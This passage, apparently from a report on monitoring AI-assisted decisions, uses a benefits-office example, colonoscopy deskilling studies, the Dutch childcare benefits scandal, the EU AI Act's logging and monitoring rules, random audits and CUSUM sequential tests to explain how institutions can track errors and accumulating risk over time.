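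The proposed fix discards discovered crimes in proportion to how much time police spend in each area. If the officer spends 90% of days in A and 10% in B, the program ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With this change, the simulated patrols moved towards the true crime rates. The fix assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are noisy and vary by area, and that their solution might not work as a result.

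The same problem can arise at the benefits office. Suppose its fraud team reviews 900 claims from one district and 100 from another, and 5% of claims are wrong in both. The team finds 45 errors in the first district and five in the second. A model trained on those counts would rate the first district nine times as risky, and the team would send even more of its reviews there. Dividing each count by the number of claims reviewed (its exposure) gives 5% for both.

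Dividing the number of errors found by the share of cases checked doesn't work for groups in which no cases are checked. A bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an office that reviews only high-scoring claims never discovers the errors among low-scoring ones. An institution can address this by reviewing a few cases at random, regardless of what the model recommends.

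### Changes in the people who use the system

A caseworker who used to check recommendations carefully may gradually stop. Suppose the AI in the benefits office gets 50 claims in 1,000 wrong and caseworkers correct 30 of them, leaving 20 errors. If caseworkers start checking less carefully and correct only 20, the office makes 30 errors. The AI's accuracy is the same, so a test of its outputs would find no change.

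A fall in overrides can therefore be a warning or good news. If an update reduced the AI's mistakes from 50 to 20 and caseworkers stopped overriding altogether, the office would still make 20 errors. To tell these situations apart, the office needs outcome labels as well as a log of overrides.

Some over-reliance on AI advice is likely. Hatmi cites a preprint in which 79.8% of 1,372 participants followed AI recommendations even when they were wrong. Correct advice raised participants' accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. On those figures, following the AI improves average accuracy unless it is wrong more than about 64% of the time. But people who follow the same advice are more likely to make the same errors, so over-reliance can reduce the average number of errors while increasing the correlation between them.

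A slower danger is that people lose the skill they need to notice the AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who had been using such a system performed without it.

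Four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of patients examined without AI afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

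The decline may have had causes other than AI, though it would be a worrying loss of skill in three months if AI caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that this sharp increase in workload could explain the result. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record.

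Another detail in the study supports this caution. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. Perhaps the doctors had become less skilled at examinations both with and without AI, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

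van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter on *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may be moving their effort to other parts of the job, as people did after the arrival of calculators. They see this as dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend recording performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the system off. In a reply printed with the letter, three authors of the Polish study describe it as a way to generate hypotheses, and call for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

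In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance without AI had changed significantly.

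These results do not directly contradict the Polish ones, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Their trial also had little data on three of the less experienced doctors, who each did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

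In a three-year study at one Japanese centre, doctors switched between rooms with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in detection in examinations without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced remained good at it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group suggests that skills acquired with AI may have carried over to examinations without it, but says that studies of deskilling differ too much for definite conclusions. There is also some evidence that trainees benefit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and report better quality measures in later examinations by those who had trained with AI.

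*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Together with the Norwegian and Japanese results, this makes lasting skill loss worth monitoring, but institutions should not assume it will happen. None of these studies covers caseworkers, who may forget how to apply a rarely used rule faster or slower than doctors forget how to spot a polyp. The benefits office could check for skill loss by occasionally giving its caseworkers claims without a recommendation and comparing their error rate with earlier results.

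### One model behind many institutions

Common causes of error also matter when a person deals with several institutions. Suppose 100,000 eligible people apply to two offices, and each office wrongly refuses 2% of them. The number refused by both depends on how correlated the errors are, even though each office's error rate stays the same. If the errors are independent, 40 people are refused twice. With a correlation of 0.05, the number is 138. If both offices follow the same model, using the same data, it is 2,000.

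Researchers call this pattern outcome homogenisation. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. For the three commercial speech systems that Toups and colleagues tested, the ratio is nearly 5.

A high ratio does not prove that the systems share a component, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all applications are straightforward and neither system gets them wrong, while two separately built systems each fail independently on 4% of the rest. Each has an overall error rate of 2%, and they both fail on 0.08% of applications. Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.04%, so the ratio is 2 even though the systems share no component.

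The pymetrics hiring records are stronger evidence for the effect of a shared supplier, since they concern real applicants and one company's algorithms. Rejections overlapped more than expected by chance in these records, but not in the experiment with large American employers that didn't share a screening provider. The two studies used different applicants and employers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the supplier's effect, but the difference is in the expected direction.

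Buying from different suppliers may not be enough to prevent the problem. Hatmi cites research in which five large language models assessed 361,000 résumés and showed very similar patterns of bias. If an office wants an appeal to be a real second chance, it should have someone decide the case before seeing the AI's recommendation. In Hatmi's simulation, asking employees to form their own view first reduced the worst losses more than spreading the work over several suppliers did. Asking for their view first worked less well where employees were less accurate than the AI.

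### When correction keeps up

Appeals and reviews counteract these effects. If the benefits office adds 20 false records to its files each month, and reviews and appeals correct a tenth of the existing ones, the total levels off at 200, because the office is then correcting as many records as it adds. If it corrected a quarter of them each month, the total would level off at 80. With no corrections, the total would reach 240 after a year and keep rising.

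False records can produce more false records, for instance when the office copies old income figures into new claims. If every 100 false records lead to five more each month, and the office still corrects a tenth of them, the total levels off at 400 instead of 200. If they lead to 12 more, errors spread faster than the office corrects them, and the total grows faster every month. An office in that position could gain more from stopping the copying than from improving its AI.

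Like residents' reports of crime in the policing model, appeals also provide information that doesn't depend on where officials chose to look. A claimant can appeal against a refusal even if the fraud team has never reviewed a claim from that district. But people who don't understand the refusal letter or can't find help are less likely to appeal, so a district with few appeals may still have many errors.

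An upheld appeal does the most good when the office checks whether the same fault affected anyone else. If the office only changes the result for the person who appealed, the fault can keep causing errors in other cases while the appeals system appears to work well.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Several of these mechanisms were present in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and sometimes made them repay thousands of euros. The government has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. An algorithm was only partly responsible, although the case is now often cited as a warning about algorithms.

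About 583,000 households receive the Dutch childcare benefit, according to the data protection authority's investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). Parliament had designed the system to pay parents quickly and check their claims afterwards, so a family found not to qualify could face a large debt long after spending the money. From 2011, partly because of political choices, the benefits department focused increasingly on fraud. Pressure to tackle fraud grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

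The department began using a risk-classification model in 2013. Its self-learning algorithm used dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, to estimate how likely an application was to contain a mistake. The model selected high-risk applications for staff to examine. It did not decide whether a family had committed fraud or how much the family had to repay.

From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In combination with other indicators, being a foreigner increased the chance of selection. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory. The department had added the indicator because of its findings in earlier checks. If those checks had concentrated on foreign applicants, the department would have found more mistakes among them, just as the police in Ensign and colleagues'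 model find more crime where they patrol.

Staff then examined the selected applications by hand to establish whether the family was entitled to the money. A human check like this should catch a model's errors, but it came after a selection that already treated some groups as more suspect, and the department's priority was to find abuse. Staff also looked up applicants' nationalities themselves when they investigated suspected organised fraud. The data protection authority found that practice discriminatory too, and switching off the model would not have stopped it.

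The harsh treatment was a matter of policy. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites the national ombudsman, who concluded in 2017 that the department's approach was disproportionately harsh, and a government advisory committee, which found that the department had deliberately sought out and overstepped the limits of enforcement.

The expected harm to a family is the chance that the model selects its application, times the chance that staff then wrongly demand money, times the damage done by the demand. With invented figures of 5%, 20% and €10,000, the expected harm is €100 per application. Halving any of the three would halve it. A fairer model could have reduced the extra burden on foreign families, but it would not have made the debts smaller or protected families whom staff investigated without the model's help.

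Correction was slow, partly because the tax authority gave out wrong information. In April 2017 someone told the data protection authority that the department was recording second nationalities and might be using nationality to choose whom to check. The tax authority replied that July that it did neither. In April 2019 the department's director admitted that this answer had been incorrect or incomplete. The department had kept using the nationality indicator for 18 months after the tip-off, though it removed the indicator before the director's admission.

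## The records and outcomes that monitoring needs

If the Dutch tax authority had kept a record of each decision, with the data the model received and the version that was running, investigators could have checked its answer about nationality for themselves. The benefits office needs the same kind of record to find out how many of its decisions are wrong, whom the errors affect and what caused them.

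### The record of one decision

The minimum record for one decision has ten parts.

| Part of the record | What the office can do with it |
|---|---|
| Case and person identifiers | Count the decisions about each person and find people with repeated errors |
| Time of the decision | Compare one month with another and find every claim decided while a fault lasted |
| Input | See which facts the system had and trace a bad data field |
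| Model and prompt version | Separate the effect of an update from a change in the claims |
| AI output | Measure the AI's accuracy apart from the caseworkers' |
| Human decision | Measure the error rate that claimants actually face |
| Override and reason | Tell whether caseworkers are correcting errors or adding them |
| Links to earlier and later decisions | Find decisions that reused a wrong figure |
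| Outcome label and its date | Calculate an error rate and compare decisions of the same age |
| Appeal and its result | Find wrongful refusals and see which groups rarely appeal |

Suppose a tribunal upholds an appeal in September because the AI system read weekly pay as monthly pay. The record shows the fault began with an update on 1 March and affects one type of payslip. The office can then search the 6,000 claims it decided from March to August, and might find 140 with that type of payslip. It can also follow the links between decisions to find another 25 that reused the wrong income. Without the record, the office would have to either reopen all 6,000 claims or correct only the one that reached the tribunal.

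The office has to save the input as the system received it. If the record only points to the claimant's current file, a later correction to that file will hide the original error.

The system's version is harder to record than it looks. For a language model, it includes the prompt, which contains the standing instructions from the office or its supplier, because changing one sentence there can alter thousands of recommendations. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the company behind an underlying model may retrain it, so a medical tool can start to behave differently even though the hospital has changed nothing. The benefits office could detect such changes by running the same 100 test claims through the system every month. Since some systems give different answers to the same question, the office should first measure how much the answers vary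 when the system hasn't changed.

The parts of a claim's record are rarely stored in one place. The AI output may be on the supplier's server, the caseworker's decision in the office's case system, and the appeal result with the tribunal. If 90% of AI outputs can be matched to a decision, and 90% of those decisions to an outcome, the office has a complete record for only 81% of claims. The other 19% may well differ from the rest, for instance because people who have moved house or changed their name are harder to match.

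Fragmented logs are among the difficulties that Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops in the spring of 2025, with about 200 outside experts as well as federal staff, and on 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

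- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service stays up
- human factors, or how people and the system interact
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and standards
- large-scale impacts on people

Participants also struggled with how to tell when a model has become stale, and with how monitoring for drift should change when staff act quickly on its findings. The second problem would arise at the benefits office if caseworkers responded to an alarm by checking the AI's output more carefully. The error rate in final decisions would fall even though the model had not improved, and only a record that keeps the AI output separate from the human decision would show this.

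One workshop participant described feedback between people and AI systems as something "we're not thinking about enough". Another asked how to document changes in users' behaviour as they use a system. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues say may be a sign that researchers have neglected the subject. The report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but its evidence consists of published papers and notes of what invited participants said, so it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is. It also concentrates on generative AI.

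### Exposure counts

Calculating an incident rate requires the total number of decisions as well as the number of incidents. Suppose a benefits office receives 10 complaints about AI-assisted decisions in January and 20 in June. If it used the AI for 200 claims in January and 1,000 in June, the complaint rate fell from 5% to 2%. If it used the AI for 1,000 claims in both months, the rate doubled from 1% to 2%. The office can't distinguish these cases from complaints alone, so it also has to log the decisions that drew no complaints.

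The office also needs exposure for each group it wants to compare. In the earlier example, where half the claimants were women, it made 144 errors a year on women's claims and 96 on men's. If women had made 7,200 of the 12,000 claims, the error rate would have been 2% for both groups.

The right unit to count depends on the question. Decisions are the natural unit for an error rate, but counting people is better for finding out how many families the office has harmed, because the same number of errors can fall on many people or on a few.

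Exposure can be hard to count when staff use AI unofficially. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that organisations don't know who is using which systems, including on personal devices. If a caseworker pastes a claim into a private chatbot account, the resulting AI-assisted decision isn't logged as one. The office would count any resulting error as purely human, which would make a comparison of decisions with and without AI misleading.

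Public incident databases don record how many decisions were made, so they can't give a failure rate, and their incident counts are also less reliable. One participant said that which incidents the databases collect depends heavily on news coverage, and Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database applies its own criteria. They also cite a paper that raises the question of how such a database could capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may not be visible in any single case. A health term missing from a care summary is an example. Incident reports are still useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to count.

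### Late and missing outcomes

An office can start logging its decisions and exposure right away, but it often has to wait for outcomes, and for some decisions it never learns them.

Delays in appeals can make a system appear to improve. Suppose the office makes 20 wrong decisions each month, and tribunals overturn two of them within three months and a total of eight within a year. At the end of December, the office's records show eight upheld appeals for January's decisions but only two for September's, although the error rate has not changed. The office should therefore compare appeals after the same amount of time, such as three months after the January and September decisions. To do this, it needs to record the date of each outcome as well as the date of each decision.

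Selective labels are outcomes that exist for only some decisions, depending on what the institution decided. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but the applicants it rejects have no loan to repay. If the bank's model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one district, its repayment data will not reveal the mistake.

Appeals in the benefits office are selective too. Suppose the office refuses 3,000 claims a year and awards 9,000, and that 5% of refusals and 1% of awards are wrong. That makes 150 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful awards, or 240 errors. If a third of the wrongly refused people appeal and win, the office sees 50 of these errors. It sees none of the wrongful awards, because the recipients have no reason to appeal. If a new refusal letter is so confusing that only a sixth of the wrongly refused people appeal and win, upheld appeals fall to 25 and the office seems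 to have halved its errors.

Asking people for feedback doesn't solve this. A participant in the NIST workshops expected only unhappy people to answer automated surveys. Others mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to find. For example, an office does this when it judges its AI by upheld appeals.

### Correct warnings that look wrong

Sometimes the outcome is known, but the decision has changed it. A hospital model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, doctors treat the patient, and the patient recovers. The record then shows a warning with no deterioration after it, even though the warning was right.

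Suppose the model raises an alert for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 40%. Doctors treat all 100, and only 10 deteriorate. A hospital that compares alerts with outcomes would conclude that 90% of the alerts were false. More effective treatment would make the model look less accurate, and the hospital might switch off a system that was preventing 30 deteriorations.

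In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured how large this distortion can become. They took a published model that uses electronic health records and changed the data as if doctors had acted on its alerts. They relabeled some untreated patients with alerts as treated, and some of those who had suffered the adverse outcome as having avoided it. They varied how often doctors acted and how often treatment worked.

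The model's score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a common measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. As treatment became more frequent and effective, the model's apparent score fell from 0.86 to 0.24, even though its predictions stayed the same.

Ansari and colleagues propose to correct the figures by estimating what would have happened without the model. For the positive predictive value, their formula is

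True value = P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A)

P(D | A) is the share of patients with an alert who deteriorate, and P(A) is the share of all patients with an alert. CE(M) is the model's causal effect on the overall probability of deterioration. The method assumes that the model affects patients only through alerts that lead to treatment. Under that assumption, CE(M) is the average effect of treatment on the people treated after the model's introduction, times their share of all patients, minus the same product for those treated before it.

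In the example, treatment lowers treated patients' risk by 30 percentage points. If the hospital treated nobody in this way before and treats 10% of patients now, CE(M) is −0.30 × 0.10, or −0.03. The correction then gives 0.10 + 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.40, the correct value.

The researchers tested their method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. In four scenarios, they repeated the simulation 100 times while increasing the weight that clinicians gave to alerts. In the simplest scenario, a new treatment arrived together with the model. In the most complex, something else, such as a new laboratory test, also led clinicians to treat more patients. When the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, the relative error was about 65% for the uncorrected positive predictive value and about 40% for the uncorrected sensitivity, the share of adverse outcomes that the model predicts.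 The corrected figures stayed close to the truth in all four scenarios.

These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The hardest assumption to meet is that the hospital knows the effect of treatment. Doctors may treat a patient because he looks grey, and if nobody records that, a comparison of treated and untreated patients will misestimate the effect. The simulation did not test this problem, because its clinicians gave no weight to information that the model lacked. If the hospital in the example believed that treatment lowered risk by 20 points instead of 30, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 30%.

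Ansari and colleagues show that such an error matters less when the model adds few treatments. If an intensive care unit is always full, a model can change which patients get a bed but not how many do. The error then nearly cancels out, provided it was the same before the unit began using the model.

The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient. A benefits office that reviews the same people every month makes a sequence of predictions, which the researchers leave to future work.

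### Random audits

The benefits office has an easier task than the hospital in one respect, because a reviewer can often establish from the documents whether a claimant was eligible on the day of the decision, even if the office refused the claim. No file shows whether a refused borrower would have repaid. A random audit therefore deals well with selective labels at the benefits office but less well at the bank.

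In a random audit, the office has an experienced reviewer decide a random sample of claims again. The reviewer should work from the original documents without seeing the AI recommendation or the first decision, since either could influence the new decision.

Suppose the office reviews 5% of its 1,000 monthly claims. That gives it 50 labels a month, with one error among them on average. In more than a third of months, the reviewer will find no errors. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, a month's audit still has a 40% chance of finding one error or none.

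After a year, the office has 600 labels and about 12 errors. The usual approximation for a 95% interval around an observed rate p from n labels is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 600, the interval runs from roughly 0.9% to 3.1%. The office has made 12,000 decisions, so it probably got between about 110 and 370 of them wrong. At $500 an error, that is a cumulative loss of between $55,000 and $185,000. To narrow the interval to half a percentage point either side of the estimate, the office would need to review about 3,000 claims a year, a quarter of the total.

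The office can learn more from the same number of reviews by checking a larger share of refusals than of awards. Of the 1,000 monthly claims, 250 are refusals and 750 are awards. Reviewing 25 of each means reviewing one refusal in ten and one award in 30. With the error rates above, a year's audit would find about 15 errors among 300 refusals and three among 300 awards. The raw rate is 18 out of 600, or 3%, which is too high because refusals are over-represented. The office corrects this by counting each refusal error ten times and each award error 30 times, which gives 240 errors in 12,000 decisions, or 2%.

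The interval around the overall rate hardly changes, but the margin of error for refusals falls from about 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The office can make this correction only if it records each claim's chance of selection. It may also be able to combine its few human labels with many AI-made ones.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more than one might expect when wrong decisions are rare. Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of those but also marks 1% of correct decisions as wrong. The measured error rate will be about 2.6%, and nearly four in ten of the decisions marked wrong will actually be correct. Having two people independently review some of the same decisions would show how often they disagree, but it would not reveal mistakes that both make because the official guidance is wrong.

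### Withholding the AI output

Auditors can't tell what would have happened to the hospital's patients without treatment. One way to find out is to withhold the AI output in a few randomly chosen cases. The system still makes and stores its prediction, but nobody sees it, so it can't affect what happens to the patient.

Of the three remedies, withholding the output at random gives the clearest evidence, because chance alone decides who goes without it. Those people bear any harm that results. Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a tool, hiding its alerts may put patients at risk. This objection is strong for a model that warns of sudden deterioration, but weaker for routine claims that a trained caseworker decides anyway.

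Suppose the benefits office withholds the AI's recommendation in 50 claims a month, and caseworkers get 3% of claims wrong without it, compared with 2% with it. That adds about six errors a year. Even if the office later learned the right answer for all 12,000 claims, the estimated difference of one percentage point would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Withholding on this scale would take several years to show reliably that the AI helps.

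Withholding outputs is easier to justify ethically while an institution is introducing a system, when working without it is still normal. A hospital could first introduce the system in half its wards, chosen at random. It would then learn how good the model was at the start, but not whether the model has since become worse.

The bank can do the equivalent by lending to a few applicants it would normally refuse. If it lends to 50 of them and 20% default, at a cost of $600 each, the bank pays about $6,000 for repayment data it could not otherwise have. A random sample of refused applicants would include some who are very unlikely to repay, and lending to them could leave them in debt. The bank might limit the experiment to people just below its cut-off, but it would then learn little about those further below.

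Causal adjustment can use every case and does not require withholding the AI output from anyone. It is the most attractive option when withholding would be dangerous and good trials have already established the effect of treatment. Without such trials, it replaces uncertainty about the model with uncertainty about the treatment's effect. The benefits office has little use for it when checking eligibility, where random audits are better. The office might need it for a tool that predicts which claimants will miss a deadline, because caseworkers would phone those claimants and many would then send their forms on time.

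Tracking whether patients or claimants do better takes fewer resources than any of these remedies, but the results are harder to interpret. Outcomes may stay the same because doctors ignore an accurate model, or improve for unrelated reasons, such as the end of winter.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help both the provider, who supplies it, and the deployer, who uses it, to monitor it.

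Article 12 specifies the contents of records only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. The Act does not specify which data to record for other uses, as the guide *Record Keeping* notes. Khan and Saeed read the article as covering model versions, inputs, outputs, times, user interactions, overrides and adverse events. Their list nearly matches the table above, but it omits the outcomes of uneventful cases and the links between decisions.

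*Article 26* of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives deployers their own duties. They must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. An office whose appeals take a year would need to keep its logs for longer than six months.

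AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* makes the provider responsible for post-market monitoring, which means monitoring a system after its release. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and, where relevant, study how the system interacts with other AI systems. That last duty comes closest to monitoring cumulative risk. But the provider may depend on deployers for outcome data, and none of the three articles mentions exposure counts or the total burden on one person.

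Articles 12 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them by adopting the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, includes access to essential services among the listed fields, so the December 2027 date is the relevant one for a benefits office.

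The Act will apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that never significantly changes the design of its old credit model has no final deadline.

The amendments did not postpone Article 72, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date is still 2 August 2026. However, they did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems. According to the Council of the European Union's notes on the 2025 proposal for the amendments, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. The final law postponed the same sections as the proposal, so on that reading Article 72 is in force but has no systems to cover until December 2027. The Commission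 must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

### Privacy and linked records

Keeping a linked record of every decision about a person also creates a risk. Years of claims, medical evidence and appeals form a detailed history of a family's health and finances, which an employee could misuse or a hacker could steal. Such data may also be kept too long. The Dutch benefits department, for example, still had old copies of people's second nationalities after it had no lawful need for them. Removing names may not be enough to protect people, since Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details in an incident report could help outsiders work out who was involved.

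The office can monitor running risk and cumulative expected loss without personal data, by keeping monthly totals of decisions and errors for each model version. To measure the burden on one person, it has to link the decisions about them, but it can pseudonymise the records by replacing the name with a code and letting a separate team hold the key. If one person ends up with two codes, the office will miss some repeated errors.

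Data minimisation means keeping only the data a purpose requires. The office could store income in bands of $500, which would still let it compare error rates for poorer and richer claimants. But it might no longer notice a fault that added $80 to everyone's income.

Limited retention means deleting data after a set time. If the office deletes all inputs after six months, three of the eight successful appeals against each month's decisions will arrive too late for it to see the system's input. It could instead keep the full input until the appeal is over or the deadline for appealing has passed, and then keep only the code, month, model version, recommendation, decision and outcome. If a fault came to light after five years, the office could then count the decisions that involved the faulty version, but it could not recalculate what each person should have received.

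Access rules limit who may open the records and require a log of everyone who does. These rules slow investigations. If a fault causes 40 extra errors a month, a two-week wait for permission allows about 20 more errors. In urgent cases, the office could let investigators open files immediately and justify the access to a data protection officer within a few days.

Checks for bias raise the hardest privacy questions, because they may require data on ethnic origin or health. The 2026 amendments allow providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. The amendments mention systems whose outputs influence later inputs as a particular concern. The office would have to show that other data would not be enough, pseudonymise the records, control and document access to them, and not share them with any other party. It would also have to delete the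 data when it had corrected the bias or when the retention period ended, whichever came first.

Deletion protects claimants, but the office would have to collect the data again to check a year later whether the bias had returned. The ban on sharing also prevents two offices from pooling these records to find out whether the same people fare badly at both. They could still compare totals for each group, as long as the groups were large enough that nobody could identify a person from the totals.

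## Statistical tests that run as decisions accumulate

The benefits office audits 50 claims a month and usually finds about one error. If it finds three, the error rate may have risen, or the result may be due to chance. Even if the error rate stays at 2%, the audit will find three or more errors about one month in 13. A statistical test can help tell a real rise from chance, but a test designed for one use becomes unreliable when the office repeats it every month.

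### The problem of repeated looks

The false alarm rate is the probability that a monitor raises an alarm even though risk has stayed within its limit. It is 5% for a single test at the usual 5% level. Over a year of independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% if the tests are monthly (1 − 0.95¹²) and 93% if they are weekly.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated three years of monthly checks on a model that never changed, with a separate 95% confidence interval for each month. All 36 intervals contained the true value in only 14% to 18% of runs, so in most runs an analyst would have wrongly reported a change in at least one month.

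Scientists have the same problem when they keep collecting data until a result looks significant. Statisticians have warned against this since the 1940s, and one called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reports that the warnings have had little effect. It cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

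When each test uses all the data so far instead of only the latest month, the tests overlap and false alarms build up more slowly, but they still build up. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated sequences of 1,000 observations and repeatedly recalculated an ordinary bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The share of sequences in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

The office could make each monthly test stricter by dividing the 5% false alarm rate by 12, which allows each test about 0.4%. With 50 audits, it would then take five errors in one month to trigger an alarm. If the true error rate doubled to 4%, the office would have only a 5% chance of finding that many in any given month. Four errors in March and four more in April would not trigger an alarm, because each test uses only that month's audits.

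### CUSUM

A sequential test carries evidence over from one decision to the next. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a widely used one that dates from 1954. It keeps a score that rises after an error and falls after a correct decision, and it signals when the score reaches a limit. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, define the score after decision t as

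Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

The weight Wₜ depends on whether the decision was wrong and on two error rates, the normal rate (here 2%) and the rate the office wants to detect (here 4%). An error is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693. A correct decision is slightly less likely at 4%, so it adds ln(0.96/0.98), or −0.0206.

The score starts at zero and can't go lower, so correct decisions leave it there until the first error raises it to 0.693. Twenty correct decisions then bring it down to 0.281, and a second error raises it to 0.974. If the first error had been followed by 34 correct decisions in a row, the score would have returned to zero. The score therefore tends to climb only if errors come more often than about once in 35 decisions. This is the case at an error rate of 4%, or one in 25 on average, but not at 2%, or one in 50.

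The office signals when the score reaches 4, which takes at least six errors. At an error rate of 4%, the score rises by an average of

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079

per decision, so it needs about 500 labelled decisions to reach the limit. (The true average is somewhat lower, because the floor at zero cancels some of the falls.) Detection delay is the time or number of decisions between a real rise in risk and the alarm. Here it is two weeks if the office labels every claim and ten months if it audits 50 claims a month. Over those ten months, the higher rate would cause 200 extra errors.

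CUSUM detects a large fault much faster. In the earlier example of a broken payroll feed, the office made 156 errors in one month. An audit of 50 claims from that month would find about eight errors, which would raise the score from zero to about 4.7, enough to trigger an alarm.

*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that the floor at zero allows quick detection of a decline even when a series of good results came just before it. Without the floor, 10,000 decisions at a 2% error rate would take the office's score to about −63. If the error rate then rose to 4%, the score would take about 8,500 more decisions to reach 4.

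The right limit depends on how many claims the office labels. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM with a limit of 4 raises a false alarm about once in 10,000 decisions when the error rate stays at 2%, or once every ten months if the office labels every claim. Raising the limit to 6 would make false alarms about eight times rarer and delay detection by about a week. If the office audits 50 claims a month, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about once in 17 years, so the office could lower the limit to 3. It would then detect the rise after about seven and a half months and have a false alarm every five or six years.

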